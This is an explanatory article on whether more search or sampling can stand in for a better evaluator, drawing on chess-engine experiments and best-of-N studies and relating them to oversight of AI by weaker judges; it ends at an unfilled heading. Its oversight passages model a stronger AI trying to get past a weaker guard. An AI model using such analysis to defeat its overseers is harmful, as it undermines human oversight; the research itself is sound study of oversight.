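# Verifier Quality and Search Compute in AI Oversight: What Game Engines and Sampling Experiments Show

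## What is being traded, and why does it matter for oversight?

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses moves by looking ahead. It tries out sequences of moves and replies, stops before the game ends, and uses a component called the evaluator to estimate which side has the better position at each stopping point. Engine builders can strengthen the program by having it search more positions or by making the evaluator more accurate, and since 1982 they have measured how much one can substitute for the other.

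People who supervise AI systems face a similar trade-off. A language model can write a thousand answers to a question, but a person or another program still has to judge which one to use. If that judge is less able than the model, the two obvious remedies are to draw more answers or find a better judge. Better judges are scarce, and drawing more answers takes only computing time, so it matters whether extra answers can substitute for a better judge.

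### How an engine picks a move

The basic design goes back to Claude Shannon. Every game of chess ends, so a machine could in principle follow every line of play to its end and work backwards to the best first move. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) showed why no machine will do this in practice. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120 variations. At one variation per microsecond, calculating the first move would take more than 10^90 years.

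A perfect evaluator would make it unnecessary to search beyond a single move. In Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, a short sum in binary shows whether a position is won or lost, so a machine need only compare the positions one move away. Chess has no known formula like this, so an engine looks some distance ahead and applies a rough formula to the positions it reaches. Shannon's example counted nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. Search can also substitute for a good evaluator, since an engine with unlimited search would need only the rules of the game to evaluate positions.

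Between the extremes, the engine combines its scores using a procedure called minimax. Suppose material is level and White can either capture a knight with the queen or make a quiet move. Black has two replies to each.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score for White | Value of White's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes knight | Recaptures the queen | −6 | −6 |
| Queen takes knight | Plays elsewhere | +3 | −6 |
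| Quiet move | Defends soundly | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet move | Loses a pawn | +1 | 0 |

Black will choose whichever reply is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth the lower of its two scores. White then picks the quiet move, which has the higher value. An engine that stopped searching right after White's own move would have scored the capture at +3, played it, and lost its queen. Looking one step further with the same evaluator is enough to correct the decision.

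Chess programmers call one move by one player a ply, so this tree is two plies deep. Each position is a node. The tree has one starting position, two positions after White's move, and four final positions, called leaves. Engines save work through alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the result and so gives the same answer as the full search. Once the engine has computed that the quiet move is worth 0 and that one reply to the capture gives −6, it can skip the other reply.

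Monte Carlo tree search grows the tree unevenly instead of searching every line to a set depth. The review *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) divides each round into four phases. The program first follows moves from the current position through the part of the tree it has already stored (selection). It then adds a new node at the edge (expansion), plays random moves from there to the end of the game (simulation), and carries the result back up to every node on the path (backpropagation). After many rounds, the nodes hold statistics on how well each move has done.

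Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped the random games in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, uses a neural network to estimate the outcome from each new position and suggest which moves to consider. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, and lost none of their 100 games. The nearly 900-fold difference overstates the value of the network's judgement, because each AlphaZero position took much more computation, the programs ran on different hardware, and the network also guided the search. Still, the match shows that a program with better judgement can play well while examining far fewer positions.

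### Measuring strength

Comparing such gains takes a common unit, and the usual one is the Elo rating. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64. FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, prints the same figure in its rating regulations for leads of 99 to 106 points.

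The Elo scale has limits that matter when reading a curve of Elo against search. Jones (2021) points out in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that ratings are relative, so adding the same constant to everyone's rating changes no prediction. Elo also assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C, which fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. Silver and colleagues note that draws are so common in high-level chess that they compress the scale. Some of the flattening in an engine's curve may therefore come from the game rather than the engine.

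### Choosing among samples

For language models, the simplest counterpart to search is best-of-N sampling, which draws N candidate answers from a generator and submits the one a verifier scores highest. The verifier can be anything that scores or accepts answers, such as a unit test, a second model or a person. The survey *Trust but Verify!* (2025) classifies this independent sampling as parallel scaling, as opposed to sequential scaling, which breaks a problem into steps.

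Best-of-N succeeds only if a correct candidate exists and the verifier picks it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) treats these as separate factors. Coverage is the probability that a correct candidate exists. If each draw is correct with probability p, coverage after N independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a generator that is right one time in five has 89% coverage after ten draws. Real problems differ in difficulty, so coverage grows more slowly. The model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally difficult, coverage after ten draws would be 96%. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems.

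An experiment that varies only the verifier shows most clearly how much depends on it. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) drew 32 answers from a small model to each of 512 grade-school mathematics questions, then selected from that fixed pool with graders of known quality. A single answer was right 21% of the time. With a perfect grader, best-of-32 reached 77%, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in the pool. When Hou flipped 10% of the grader's verdicts at random, success fell to 53%, and with 30% flipped it fell to 29%. At 50% the verdicts were random, and selection did no better than taking one answer. A grader that checked only whether the answer had the required format also gave no improvement.

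Random flips are a convenient way to model error, but they are probably less harmful than a real judge's errors, because a human or AI judge who finds one wrong answer persuasive will tend to find similar wrong answers persuasive too.

### Oversight by a weaker judge

Hou could measure the graders' accuracy because the right answers were known. Oversight is harder when supervisors cannot reliably check a system's work. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, though the term has shifted in meaning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used the term to mean making effective use of limited human supervision. Bowman and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills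 a task requires. An overseer who is only short of time can check a sample of the work and extrapolate, but one who lacks the necessary skill may approve the wrong answer however long they look at it. The second meaning makes the comparison with game engines interesting, since a weak evaluator is also limited in what it can detect in a position.

In this comparison, the overseer's judgement corresponds to the evaluator, the stronger system supplies the candidate moves, and sampling takes the place of search. Some researchers already hope to improve oversight by using more computation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists giving less capable overseers more computational resources among the common themes of the field, alongside debate between capable systems, but warns that these methods might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to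 Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) models oversight as a game between a weaker guard and a stronger opponent trying to get past it. It gives each player an Elo rating, as in chess, fitted to the results of the games. The ratings measure how much a gap in ability lowers the guard's chance of winning, but not how much extra search would close the gap.

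### Three possible answers

One way to try to match the success that a better verifier reaches on a modest budget is to keep a weak verifier fixed and increase the number of samples drawn or positions searched.

One possibility is substitution, where a weak verifier can always match a stronger one if it is given enough extra search. The exchange rate is the factor by which search must increase to match a given improvement in judgement. Substitution is compatible with diminishing returns, because the weak verifier may still reach the target even if each doubling of search adds a little less than the one before. But an exchange rate of a million would make substitution impractical for anyone with limited compute.

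Under a ceiling, success levels off below the target no matter how large the budget is. In Iyengar's example, a majority vote among the samples selects the answer. On MATH, coverage climbs to 98%, meaning that nearly every problem has a right answer among the samples, but the vote stays near 43% correct. With a verifier that accepts or rejects candidates, the ceiling depends on how often the generator is right and how often the verifier errs.

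The worst case is reversal, where more search lowers success. Researchers found it in games in the early 1980s. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013, written in 1985) describes an artificial game called board splitting. Two players take turns cutting up a board of random ones and zeros, keeping one part and discarding the rest, until a single square decides the winner. Counting the ones on the remaining board is a fairly accurate way to judge who is winning, but on large enough boards, programs that used this count chose worse moves when they looked further ahead.

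Whether more search can make up for a weaker verifier can depend on how good a verifier it has to match and on the compute budget. With more search, the same verifier might match a slightly better one but level off before matching a much better one, and its results might get worse if search increases further. A study that stops at 32 samples therefore cannot rule out a plateau or decline at 32,000.

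### Looking ahead and drawing again

Board splitting raises the question of why deeper search helps in ordinary games. Minimax is optimal when the scores at the leaves are true, but an engine has only estimates, and taking the highest and lowest of many noisy estimates tends to select those with the largest errors. Repeating this at every ply could easily compound the errors.

Judea Pearl, who devised board splitting, proposed that early endings, such as checkmates in the middle of a game, offset the noise that deeper search adds. Most real games are full of these endings, which he called traps. The value of a finished position is exact, and scores near it are more reliable, so a deeper search gains accuracy by reaching more traps. Board splitting has none, because every game lasts the same number of turns. Abramson tested Pearl's explanation by enabling the evaluator to recognise certain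 forced wins before the end. He had programs with the old and new evaluators play 100 random games at each search depth. Wherever the old evaluator did worse with depth, the new one did not. He tried only a few board sizes, so the result supports Pearl's idea but falls well short of proving it.

*Why Minimax Works* (Lustrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) argues instead that deeper searches reach positions where the evaluator is less likely to err, and that this alone is enough to prevent the reversal. The two explanations disagree about what a game needs for search to work, but in both, lookahead gives an unchanged evaluator easier positions to judge. The same thing happened in the example of the captured knight, where counting pieces gave the wrong verdict in the middle of the exchange and the right one a ply later.

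AlphaZero uses the game to correct its evaluator, as well as to help it during a search. It plays against itself to the end, scores the result by the rules, and trains its network to predict that result.

Drawing more answers from a language model does neither of these things. The thousandth answer to a question is no easier to judge than the first, and a verifier that accepts one wrong answer in ten will still accept one in ten when it has more answers to choose from. This is the main reason to doubt that the experience of engine builders applies to oversight.

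The two kinds of search cannot always be told apart by whether they use a tree. Some systems run Monte Carlo tree search over the steps of a language model's reasoning, which resembles the search in a chess program. But as *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) explains, these searches rely on an external verifier to score the intermediate steps. The verifier is commonly a model trained to judge whether each step is sound, so its scores are judgments that can be wrong. Best-of-N sampling with a formal proof checker uses no tree, yet the checker's verdict on each sample is as definite as checkmate.

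If access to settled facts explains the difference, a chess evaluator should keep improving with deeper search, while a fallible verifier choosing among samples should level off. Giving an overseer consequences to check, such as a program's output or a refuted step in an argument, should then raise the level it reaches. If a fixed, fallible judge's choices kept improving over many thousands of samples without such consequences to check, that would be good evidence that access to settled facts matters less than it seems to.

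## Does deeper search always help a fixed evaluator?

The most direct test is to play versions of a program against each other that share an evaluator and differ only in search depth. Ken Thompson did this in 1982 with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. His versions searched three to eight plies, and each played 20 games against the version one ply deeper. Kaindl's *Minimaxing Theory and Practice* reprints the ratings, which climb from 1091 at three plies to 2320 at eight. The average gain is 246 Elo per ply, enough for the deeper program to take about 80% of the points.

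Belle's two largest gains came from the last two increases in search depth, although most people had expected the gains to shrink as the search got deeper. Joe Condon and Thompson repeated the experiment in 1983 with versions searching from four to nine plies, all playing each other. They found a gain of 217 Elo per ply, with at most a hint that the gains were shrinking. Several other programs, including Hitech and its simplified version, Lotech, later gained between about 195 and 232 Elo per ply.

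Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to examine, so an engine that gains a steady 200 Elo per ply still needs exponentially more computation for its rating to rise linearly.

### Short matches and long ones

Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, objected that matches of this length could not show whether returns diminish. Suppose the deeper version scores 15 points out of 20, or 75%. The standard error of that score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or about 0.097, so the 95% range for its true score runs from 56% to 94%. The extra ply could therefore be worth anything from about 40 to 480 Elo. A short match is enough to show that an eight-ply Belle beats a three-ply one, but Heinz estimated that it takes at least 1,000 games a match to tell whether the eighth ply adds less than the fourth.

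He then ran seven matches, 14,650 games in all, between versions of Fritz 6, a strong commercial engine, whose search depths differed by one ply. The opponents played each opening twice, with colours reversed. To check the openings, he also had two identical eight-ply versions play 2,500 games, in which White scored 51.4%. The depths are nominal, because Fritz, like most chess programs, searches some lines further than others.

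| Plies | Games | Deeper version won | Drawn | Deeper version lost | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | +159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | +169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | +137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | +118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | +112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | +101 |
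| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | +84 |

The deeper version won every match, but its margin kept falling after the second match. Heinz concluded with 95% confidence that the last four gains were smaller than the first two, but he could not determine how quickly the gains were shrinking.

Draws rose from 31% to 52% of games, which may account for some of the decline, but the decline remains when draws are excluded. The seven-ply version won 5.6 games for every one it lost to the six-ply version, while the twelve-ply version won three for every one it lost to the eleven-ply version.

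Instead of having programs play games, other researchers counted how often one more ply changes a program's preferred move. Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn ran the program Crafty on 347 positions, and it switched moves in 15 to 17% of them at each step between nine and fourteen plies. Heinz found a rate of about 15% at sixteen plies with his own program, DarkThought. These steady rates are compatible with falling gains, because the new moves may be only slightly better than the old ones.

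How quickly returns diminish also depends on the evaluator. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran Crafty, Rybka and Shredder on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. The pattern depended on the quality of the program's evaluator and how far ahead one side was, and to a lesser extent on the phase of the game and the material on the board. Fritz's curve is therefore a poor guide to what another program would gain from the same extra plies.

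### A frozen network with more search

In *Efficient Thinking*, a self-published white paper, Alsakka (2026) froze a small neural network of 3.45 million parameters, varied only the search around it, and rated it against versions of Stockfish at fixed strengths. Playing its first choice without any search, the network rated 2448 Elo. Monte Carlo tree search with 800 simulations, or rounds of search, added 286 points and brought it to 2734. Doubling the simulations four times, up to 12,800, gave ratings of 2780, 2839, 2903 and 2967, which Alsakka summarizes as about 55 Elo per doubling.

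The error bars on these ratings run from ±76 to ±115, larger than the gain from any single doubling. The total rise of 233 points over the four doublings is larger than the error bars at both ends added together, so the network clearly kept gaining. But the data fit either a steady gain of 55 points per doubling or one that slowly shrinks. Alsakka argues that the evaluator must eventually limit what search can add, but the measurements do not reach that limit.

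The same experiment suggests that self-play ratings like Belle's may overstate the benefit of deeper search. The version with 3,200 simulations was 260 Elo stronger than the version with 800 when they played each other, but only 105 Elo stronger when measured against Stockfish. One possible reason is that two versions of a program misjudge the same kinds of position, so the deeper one is especially good at exploiting the shallower one's mistakes. If so, an extra ply was worth less than 246 Elo to Belle against other opponents.

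Alsakka also tested the network with fixed-depth alpha-beta search. A one-ply search did 34 Elo worse than no search, which Alsakka explains by saying that it captures pieces without looking far enough ahead to see the recapture. Six plies of search added 447 Elo, but at seven plies the rating fell from 2575 to 2513, and Alsakka concludes that fixed-depth search levels off near 2550.

Neither finding is well supported. Each is smaller than the error of about 100 points that Alsakka allows for, and two neighbouring depths are weak evidence for a plateau. The network's rating without search also drifts from 1661 to 2187 during the comparison, although the network is supposed to stay the same. Alsakka had already found such ratings misleading. A modified search seemed to match the ordinary one in almost a fifth of the computing time, but over thousands of direct games it proved about 200 Elo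 weaker with the same number of simulations.

Still, fixed-depth search might stop improving sooner, because minimax keeps only the extreme score from each branch, while Monte Carlo tree search averages many scores. More than forty years earlier, two researchers had worried about how minimax affects errors.

### How deeper search can make decisions worse

In 1980 Donald Beal built a simple mathematical model to find out why scores backed up through minimax are more reliable than the evaluator's own scores, but in his model they were slightly less reliable. Dana Nau had reached a similar result in his 1979 doctoral thesis. Nau (1980) reported in *Pathology on Game Trees* that, for an infinite class of game trees, searching deeper makes the decision "more and more random". Researchers call this game-tree pathology.

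Suppose that every position is either won or lost for the player about to move, that each player always has two moves, and that 61.8% of positions are won for the mover. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. Both moves leave the opponent in a won position with probability 0.618², or 38.2%, so 61.8% of the positions one move earlier are also won for the mover. The proportion is the same at every level, which keeps the game balanced however long it lasts.

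Suppose the evaluator misjudges each leaf 10% of the time, independently of the others. *Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009) calculates the chance of a wrong verdict one ply up for each combination of moves.

| The mover's two moves | Share of positions | What makes the verdict wrong | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lose | 38.2% | The evaluator misjudges at least one leaf | 19% |
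| One wins, one loses | 47.2% | It misjudges the winning move and gets the losing one right | 9% |
| Both win | 14.6% | It misjudges both leaves | 1% |

Weighting the chances by the shares gives

0.382 × 0.19 + 0.472 × 0.09 + 0.146 × 0.01 ≈ 0.117.

Judging the position directly is wrong 10% of the time, and looking one ply ahead is wrong 11.7% of the time. The increase comes from positions where every move loses, because overrating a single move makes a lost position look won. Repeating the calculation with the new error rates gives about 14% after two plies, 16% after three and 19% after four.

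These are errors in judging positions, and a program that makes them could still choose good moves. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, therefore calculated how often a program picks the right move in board splitting, Pearl's game with a board of ones and zeros. He considered positions where one of two moves wins and the other loses, so guessing is right half the time. With 15 moves left, a program that counted the ones after a one-ply search chose correctly 58.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 53.8% at ten plies and 50.1% at thirteen. It rose to 100% at fourteen plies because the search could then determine which move won.

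The evaluator in this game becomes much more accurate towards the end. With three moves left, a one-ply search picks the right move 94.7% of the time. Deeper searches therefore used more accurate evaluations but still chose worse moves. Pearl calculated that in games of this kind the evaluator's error would have to fall by more than half with every extra ply to prevent the decline.

Having more options per move makes the problem worse. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) reports simulations of games with five moves left. With two options per move, searching three plies deep instead of one raised the share of correct decisions from 84% to 89%. With six options per move, the same change lowered it from 68% to 64%. Nau also proved that, under certain conditions, if there are enough options per move, deeper search makes it increasingly likely that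 all the available moves receive the same top score, so the program has to choose among them at random.

### Why chess mostly escapes

Deeper search clearly helps in chess, although by the models' arithmetic it should do serious harm, because chess has far more than six options per move. The discrepancy probably comes from the models' assumptions, and researchers have argued for decades about which ones matter.

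One possible cause is that neighbouring positions are independent. In board splitting, the two halves of a board are unrelated. A chess move changes only one or two pieces, so a player who is a rook up before the move is usually a rook up after it. Nau tested this by filling the board differently. He gave every move in the tree a random value of plus or minus one and let the sum along the path decide the winner, so that positions reached by similar paths had similar strength. He kept the rules and the evaluator the same. With 14 moves left, the share of correct decisions now rose from 87.7% at one ply to 98.1% at twelve.

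However, Kaindl points out that the same evaluator is more accurate in the new game to begin with. At one ply with 14 moves left, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 60.1% in the original game. Some of the improvement may come from that higher accuracy rather than from the similarity between neighbouring positions.

Pearl accepted that strong enough similarity would solve the problem but doubted that chess has it, since one stupid move can ruin almost any good position. Kaindl answered that a full search spends most of its time on positions where a player has already made such a move. Most of those positions are so lopsided that another blunder will not change the winner and even a crude evaluator judges them correctly.

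Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, sampled chess positions and used deep Stockfish searches to estimate how many of the alternatives to a good move would give the opponent the advantage. In 40 to 50% of positions, more than nine in ten alternatives did. By 36 plies into the game, most positions had either more than nine in ten such alternatives or fewer than one in ten. So Pearl and Kaindl may each have been describing a real part of chess. However, the measure probably exaggerates how unforgiving chess is, because it ignores draws and counts a slip from slightly better to slightly worse as a reversal.

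The rival explanation is that deeper searches reach positions that are easier to judge, which does not require neighbouring positions to be similar. The early models allowed only wins and losses, whereas a chess evaluator can return thousands of different scores. In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek describes a version of Beal's model that uses real numbers instead of wins and losses and adds random noise to each score. With these changes, the pathology disappeared. Each move changes the true score by a limited amount, so positions close to a balanced starting point are also close to balanced, and a little noise can make a narrow win look like a loss. Further down the tree, some positions are clearly won or lost, and the same amount of noise rarely changes which side appears to be winning. When Luštrek allowed only a few distinct scores, the pathology came back, because minimax discards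 the highest and lowest values at each level until only two are left.

A simpler version of this idea, that chess evaluators get better as the game nears its end, has little support. Kaindl saw no such improvement in the evaluators that real programs used. Nau consulted Thompson and another chess programmer, and called these evaluators notoriously inaccurate in the endgame. At any stage of the game, a position deep in the search tree can be easier to judge because one side has just lost a queen.

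Kaindl also disputes Pearl's theory that deeper search helps because some games end early, as in checkmate. At the fourth World Computer Chess Championship, finished games usually made up less than 0.1% of the positions in the search tree of a program called Merlin, and seldom as much as 1%. Deeper search helped even when it reached no finished games. Kaindl argues that it helps by reaching quiet positions, where no capture or other sharp change is pending and a count of the pieces is reliable. He could not prove this because his model was too complicated to analyse. But if he is right, search can help a great deal without reaching a final result, as long as it reaches positions that the evaluator can score reliably.

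Search may also add information that the evaluator lacks. The Chessprogramming Wiki reports a 1994 experiment in which Beal and Martin Smith replaced the evaluator's scores with random numbers and found that deeper search still led to better chess. A likely reason is that the highest of 40 random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of five, so minimax favours positions that give a player many moves and the opponent few. Having more moves is usually an advantage in chess.

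### Exceptions within ordinary games

Later work has focused less on whether a game is pathological and more on where in the game deeper search leads to worse decisions. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found such situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. They were most likely when there were many options per move, little similarity between nearby positions and few distinct scores, which suggests that the rival explanations were each partly right.

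Wilson and colleagues argue that looking ahead increases the error in some places in every interesting game, because every such game has positions where all the moves lose. They propose keeping an estimate of the chance of error with each score. The program then judges a position directly whenever looking ahead would make an error more likely. In one small example, this cuts the chance of a wrong verdict at the root from 17.3% to 9.1%. In the game of board splitting, with a 10% evaluator error, their method was the only one of three that did not get worse with depth.

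A chess program that used this method for protection would search much less deeply in the same time, because the method has no known counterpart to alpha-beta pruning. The method also assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent, but a real evaluator that misjudges a position tends to misjudge the positions that follow from it.

Deeper search can also hurt when the search averages its evaluations. Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial games in which Monte Carlo tree search makes worse decisions the longer it runs, and they proved that this can happen even with a perfect evaluator. Their proof requires an exploration setting so high that the search spreads its effort almost evenly over the tree. With 800 simulations, that setting would have to exceed 6,000, whereas Alsakka used 1.5 in a slightly different formula. The proof therefore assumes conditions far from those used in practice,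 but Nguyen and Ramanujan's experiments also showed the decline in a range of games from the same family.

### An endgame without checkmate

In *Search Versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko studied a real chess endgame, king and rook against king, for which a database gives the exact number of moves to checkmate from each of about 25,000 winning positions. The longest win takes 16 moves, or 32 plies. They added random noise to each entry, used the corrupted database as an evaluator, and searched up to 32 plies with it. This let them set the evaluator's quality and the search depth separately.

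Deeper search seemed to make the scores no more accurate, or even less accurate. White always picks the move that seems to lead to the quickest mate, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is often too low, so the backed-up scores became too optimistic. But the error was similar for all the available moves, so it largely preserved their order. Once Sadikov and colleagues subtracted this common error, deeper search did make the scores more accurate.

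They conclude that similarity between neighbouring positions and the presence of traps cannot explain why minimax works, because this endgame has plenty of both and the raw scores still did not improve. That conclusion is too strong as a reply to Nau, because his board-splitting figures count correct moves, and an error that affects all moves equally would not have changed them.

The results of playing the positions out matter more for the choice between search and judgement. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 moves, White played almost perfectly without any search. With more noise, deeper search improved White's play up to a point and then stopped helping. The noisier the evaluator, the worse White's play was when it levelled off. With noise of five moves or more, White could not force mate within the allowed 50 moves at any search depth.

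Such a plateau is odd in a game where a search to the end settles everything. It arose because the program could recognise a stalemate or the loss of its rook, but not checkmate, and relied on the corrupted database for the distance to mate. If the program had been able to recognise checkmate, a 32-ply search would have solved every position, however bad the evaluator. Without that ability, noise in the database still limited White's play even when the search went deeper than the longest win.

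## How much search is a better evaluator worth?

Because ordinary chess programs keep gaining from deeper search, the benefit of a better evaluator can be expressed as an equivalent increase in search. The method is to hold the search fixed, improve the evaluator, and divide the resulting rating gain by the gain from extra search. The estimates range from about two to several hundred times as much search, and much of the spread comes from how much search the programs were already doing.

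### Adding knowledge at a fixed depth

In *The Utility of Expert Knowledge* (1985), Schaeffer and Marsland divided the evaluator of their chess program Phoenix into eight routines, each covering one kind of chess knowledge. They started with only the tactics routine. In each round, they tested each remaining routine in a 20-game match between the program with it and the program without it, then kept the most useful one. All versions searched five plies. The games began from ten positions, each ten moves into a game, and each version played both sides of every position. If a game reached the endgame, another program, Cray Blitz, judged the final position, scoring a lead of a full pawn as a win and smaller advantages as fractions of a point.

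The tactics version had a rating of 1110 and the complete program 1786. Schaeffer and Marsland took an extra ply to be worth about 250 points, following Thompson's work on Belle, and asked how far knowledge could make up for a shallower search. Their figures imply an answer:

(1786 − 1110) / 250 = 676 / 250 ≈ 2.7 plies.

The complete program at five plies should therefore have been about as strong as the tactics version at seven or eight. In brute-force programs of the time, each ply multiplied the number of positions by roughly 5.5, so 2.7 more plies required about 100 times as much search (5.5^2.7).

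A small change in the points gained per ply changes that factor a lot, because the number of plies is an exponent. The figure of 250 points per ply came from a different program. According to Heinz, Schaeffer later measured 228 points per ply for Phoenix itself, which would make the knowledge worth 3.0 plies, or nearly 160 times the search. At 200 points per ply, the average for a program called The Turk, the factor would be about 320.

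The 676 points are also uncertain, because they are the sum of results from seven matches, and an even match of 20 games has a standard error of nearly 80 Elo. Seven such errors combine to about 200 points, although scoring some games in fractions reduces this a little. Keeping the best performer in each round also favours routines that were lucky in their match. But the complete Phoenix had a tournament rating of 1840, close to the 1786 from the experiment, and Schaeffer and Marsland had determined the starting rating of 1110 by experiment, so the total is more reliable than the contribution of any single routine.

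A fixed-depth comparison also leaves out the time needed to compute the extra knowledge. Under a time limit, the complete program would have searched fewer positions than the tactics version and lost some of its advantage.

Not every addition helped. Almost half the gain came from the routine for space and mobility, which was the simplest to program and needed no real chess expertise. The three largest routines produced the three smallest gains. When Schaeffer and Marsland added the pawn-structure routine early on, the program lost to the version without it by 8.85 to 11.15, and the complete program often played better without it too. They suspected a bug, or that Phoenix lacked the simpler knowledge the routine depended on. The routine for pawn weaknesses mattered much more in the complete program than in a simple one. The number of rules in an evaluator is therefore a poor guide to its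 quality, and the exchange rate applies only to knowledge that improves play.

### Does search make knowledge redundant?

If knowledge were worth the same at every depth, two evaluators would gain equally from each extra ply. Hans Berliner and colleagues tested this in 1990 with the chess program Hitech and Lotech, a variant with less chess knowledge. They ran both programs at depths of four to nine plies and played every version against every other in 16-game matches, 1,056 games in all. According to Heinz, Lotech gained an average of 232 Elo per extra ply and Hitech gained 195.

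Over five extra plies, the 37-point difference adds up, so by these averages Hitech's lead would be 185 points smaller at nine plies than at four. A plausible reason is that a deeper search finds some of what the missing knowledge would have supplied. For example, a rule that penalises an exposed piece adds little once the search is deep enough to include the piece's capture.

But the evidence is thin. With so few games in each match, Heinz judged the results not statistically significant.

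Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, graph the trade-off with search on one axis and knowledge on the other. A curve joins the combinations that play equally well, and its slope at any point is the exchange rate between search and knowledge. If each addition to search improves play less than the last, replacing the same amount of knowledge takes more and more search, and the curve bends.

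Drawing the curve requires a better measure of knowledge than the number of rules. Junghanns and Schaeffer used what they called a "noisy oracle", a source of correct answers to which an experimenter adds errors to control the quality of its knowledge. They supported their curve with experiments in chess, Othello and checkers. The corrupted endgame database of Sadikov and colleagues relies on the same idea.

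Belle's steady gains per ply seemed to contradict diminishing returns. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, argued that returns do diminish, but that chess programs searching up to nine plies make so many errors that they hide the effect. A deeper program can keep winning as long as its opponent keeps blundering. They also pointed to the unusual length of games between versions of one program, which lets a small advantage per move add up. Heinz doubted that these claims would survive a rigorous statistical test, though his own matches with Fritz later showed the gains falling. Diminishing returns are therefore better supported than the explanation of why early experiments missed them.

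### A fast program against a knowledgeable one

Comparing programs at equal depth is artificial, since a program with a simpler evaluator can use the time it saves to search deeper. *Search and Knowledge in Lines of Action* (2003), by Darse Billings and Yngvi Björnsson, compared two programs given equal time. In Lines of Action, each player starts with twelve pieces on a chessboard. A piece moves in a straight line, by exactly as many squares as there are pieces on that line, and a player wins by connecting all their remaining pieces into one group.

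Björnsson's program, YL, had a simple evaluator and ran 22 times faster than Billings's program, MONA, which had a much more detailed one. Their results changed with the time limit.

| Time per move | Result | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Short limits | YL scored about 80% | YL by about 240 |
| 128 seconds | YL scored 65.75% | YL by about 113 |
| 8 hours (earlier versions) | MONA won 7 to 1 | MONA by about 340 |

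At 128 seconds a move, YL still searched almost three plies deeper than MONA but had lost more than half of its Elo lead, so its extra depth had become less valuable relative to MONA's knowledge. MONA's evaluator was worth less than a 22-fold increase in speed at 128 seconds, and apparently more than that at eight hours.

Eight games are too few to measure the size of MONA's lead. Even if the two programs were equally strong, MONA would win at least seven of eight games 3.5% of the time, ignoring draws. But if YL had kept the winning rate it showed at 128 seconds, MONA would have done this well only 0.3% of the time. So something had changed in MONA's favour, probably the extra time, although Billings and Björnsson had also altered the programs between the two tests.

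Lotech's results seem to show the opposite, since its lack of knowledge mattered less as the search got deeper. But Hitech and Lotech searched to the same depth, so their results isolate the value of knowledge. YL had less knowledge than MONA but searched three plies deeper, and that lead loses value as both programs search further. YL's advantage will shrink if the value of the three extra plies falls faster than the value of the knowledge it lacks.

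Figures from other programs show that this is possible. The summed gains in Heinz's matches make Fritz about 465 Elo stronger at eight plies than at five, and about 297 stronger at twelve than at nine, so the same three-ply lead was worth 168 points less at the greater depth. If the disadvantage from missing knowledge also shrank by 37 points with each ply, as it did for Lotech, the fast program would recover 148 points when both programs searched four plies deeper. The knowledgeable program would still gain a net 20 points. These numbers come from different programs and a different game, so they show only that Lotech's result and MONA's can both be right.

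The kind of knowledge probably matters too. Search quickly makes a rule about exposed pieces redundant, but searching a few more plies may not help much in judging whether scattered pieces will connect twenty moves later. MONA may have had a larger advantage in long-term knowledge than Hitech had over Lotech. Lotech's larger gain per ply could also be due to chance.

### Stockfish's neural evaluator

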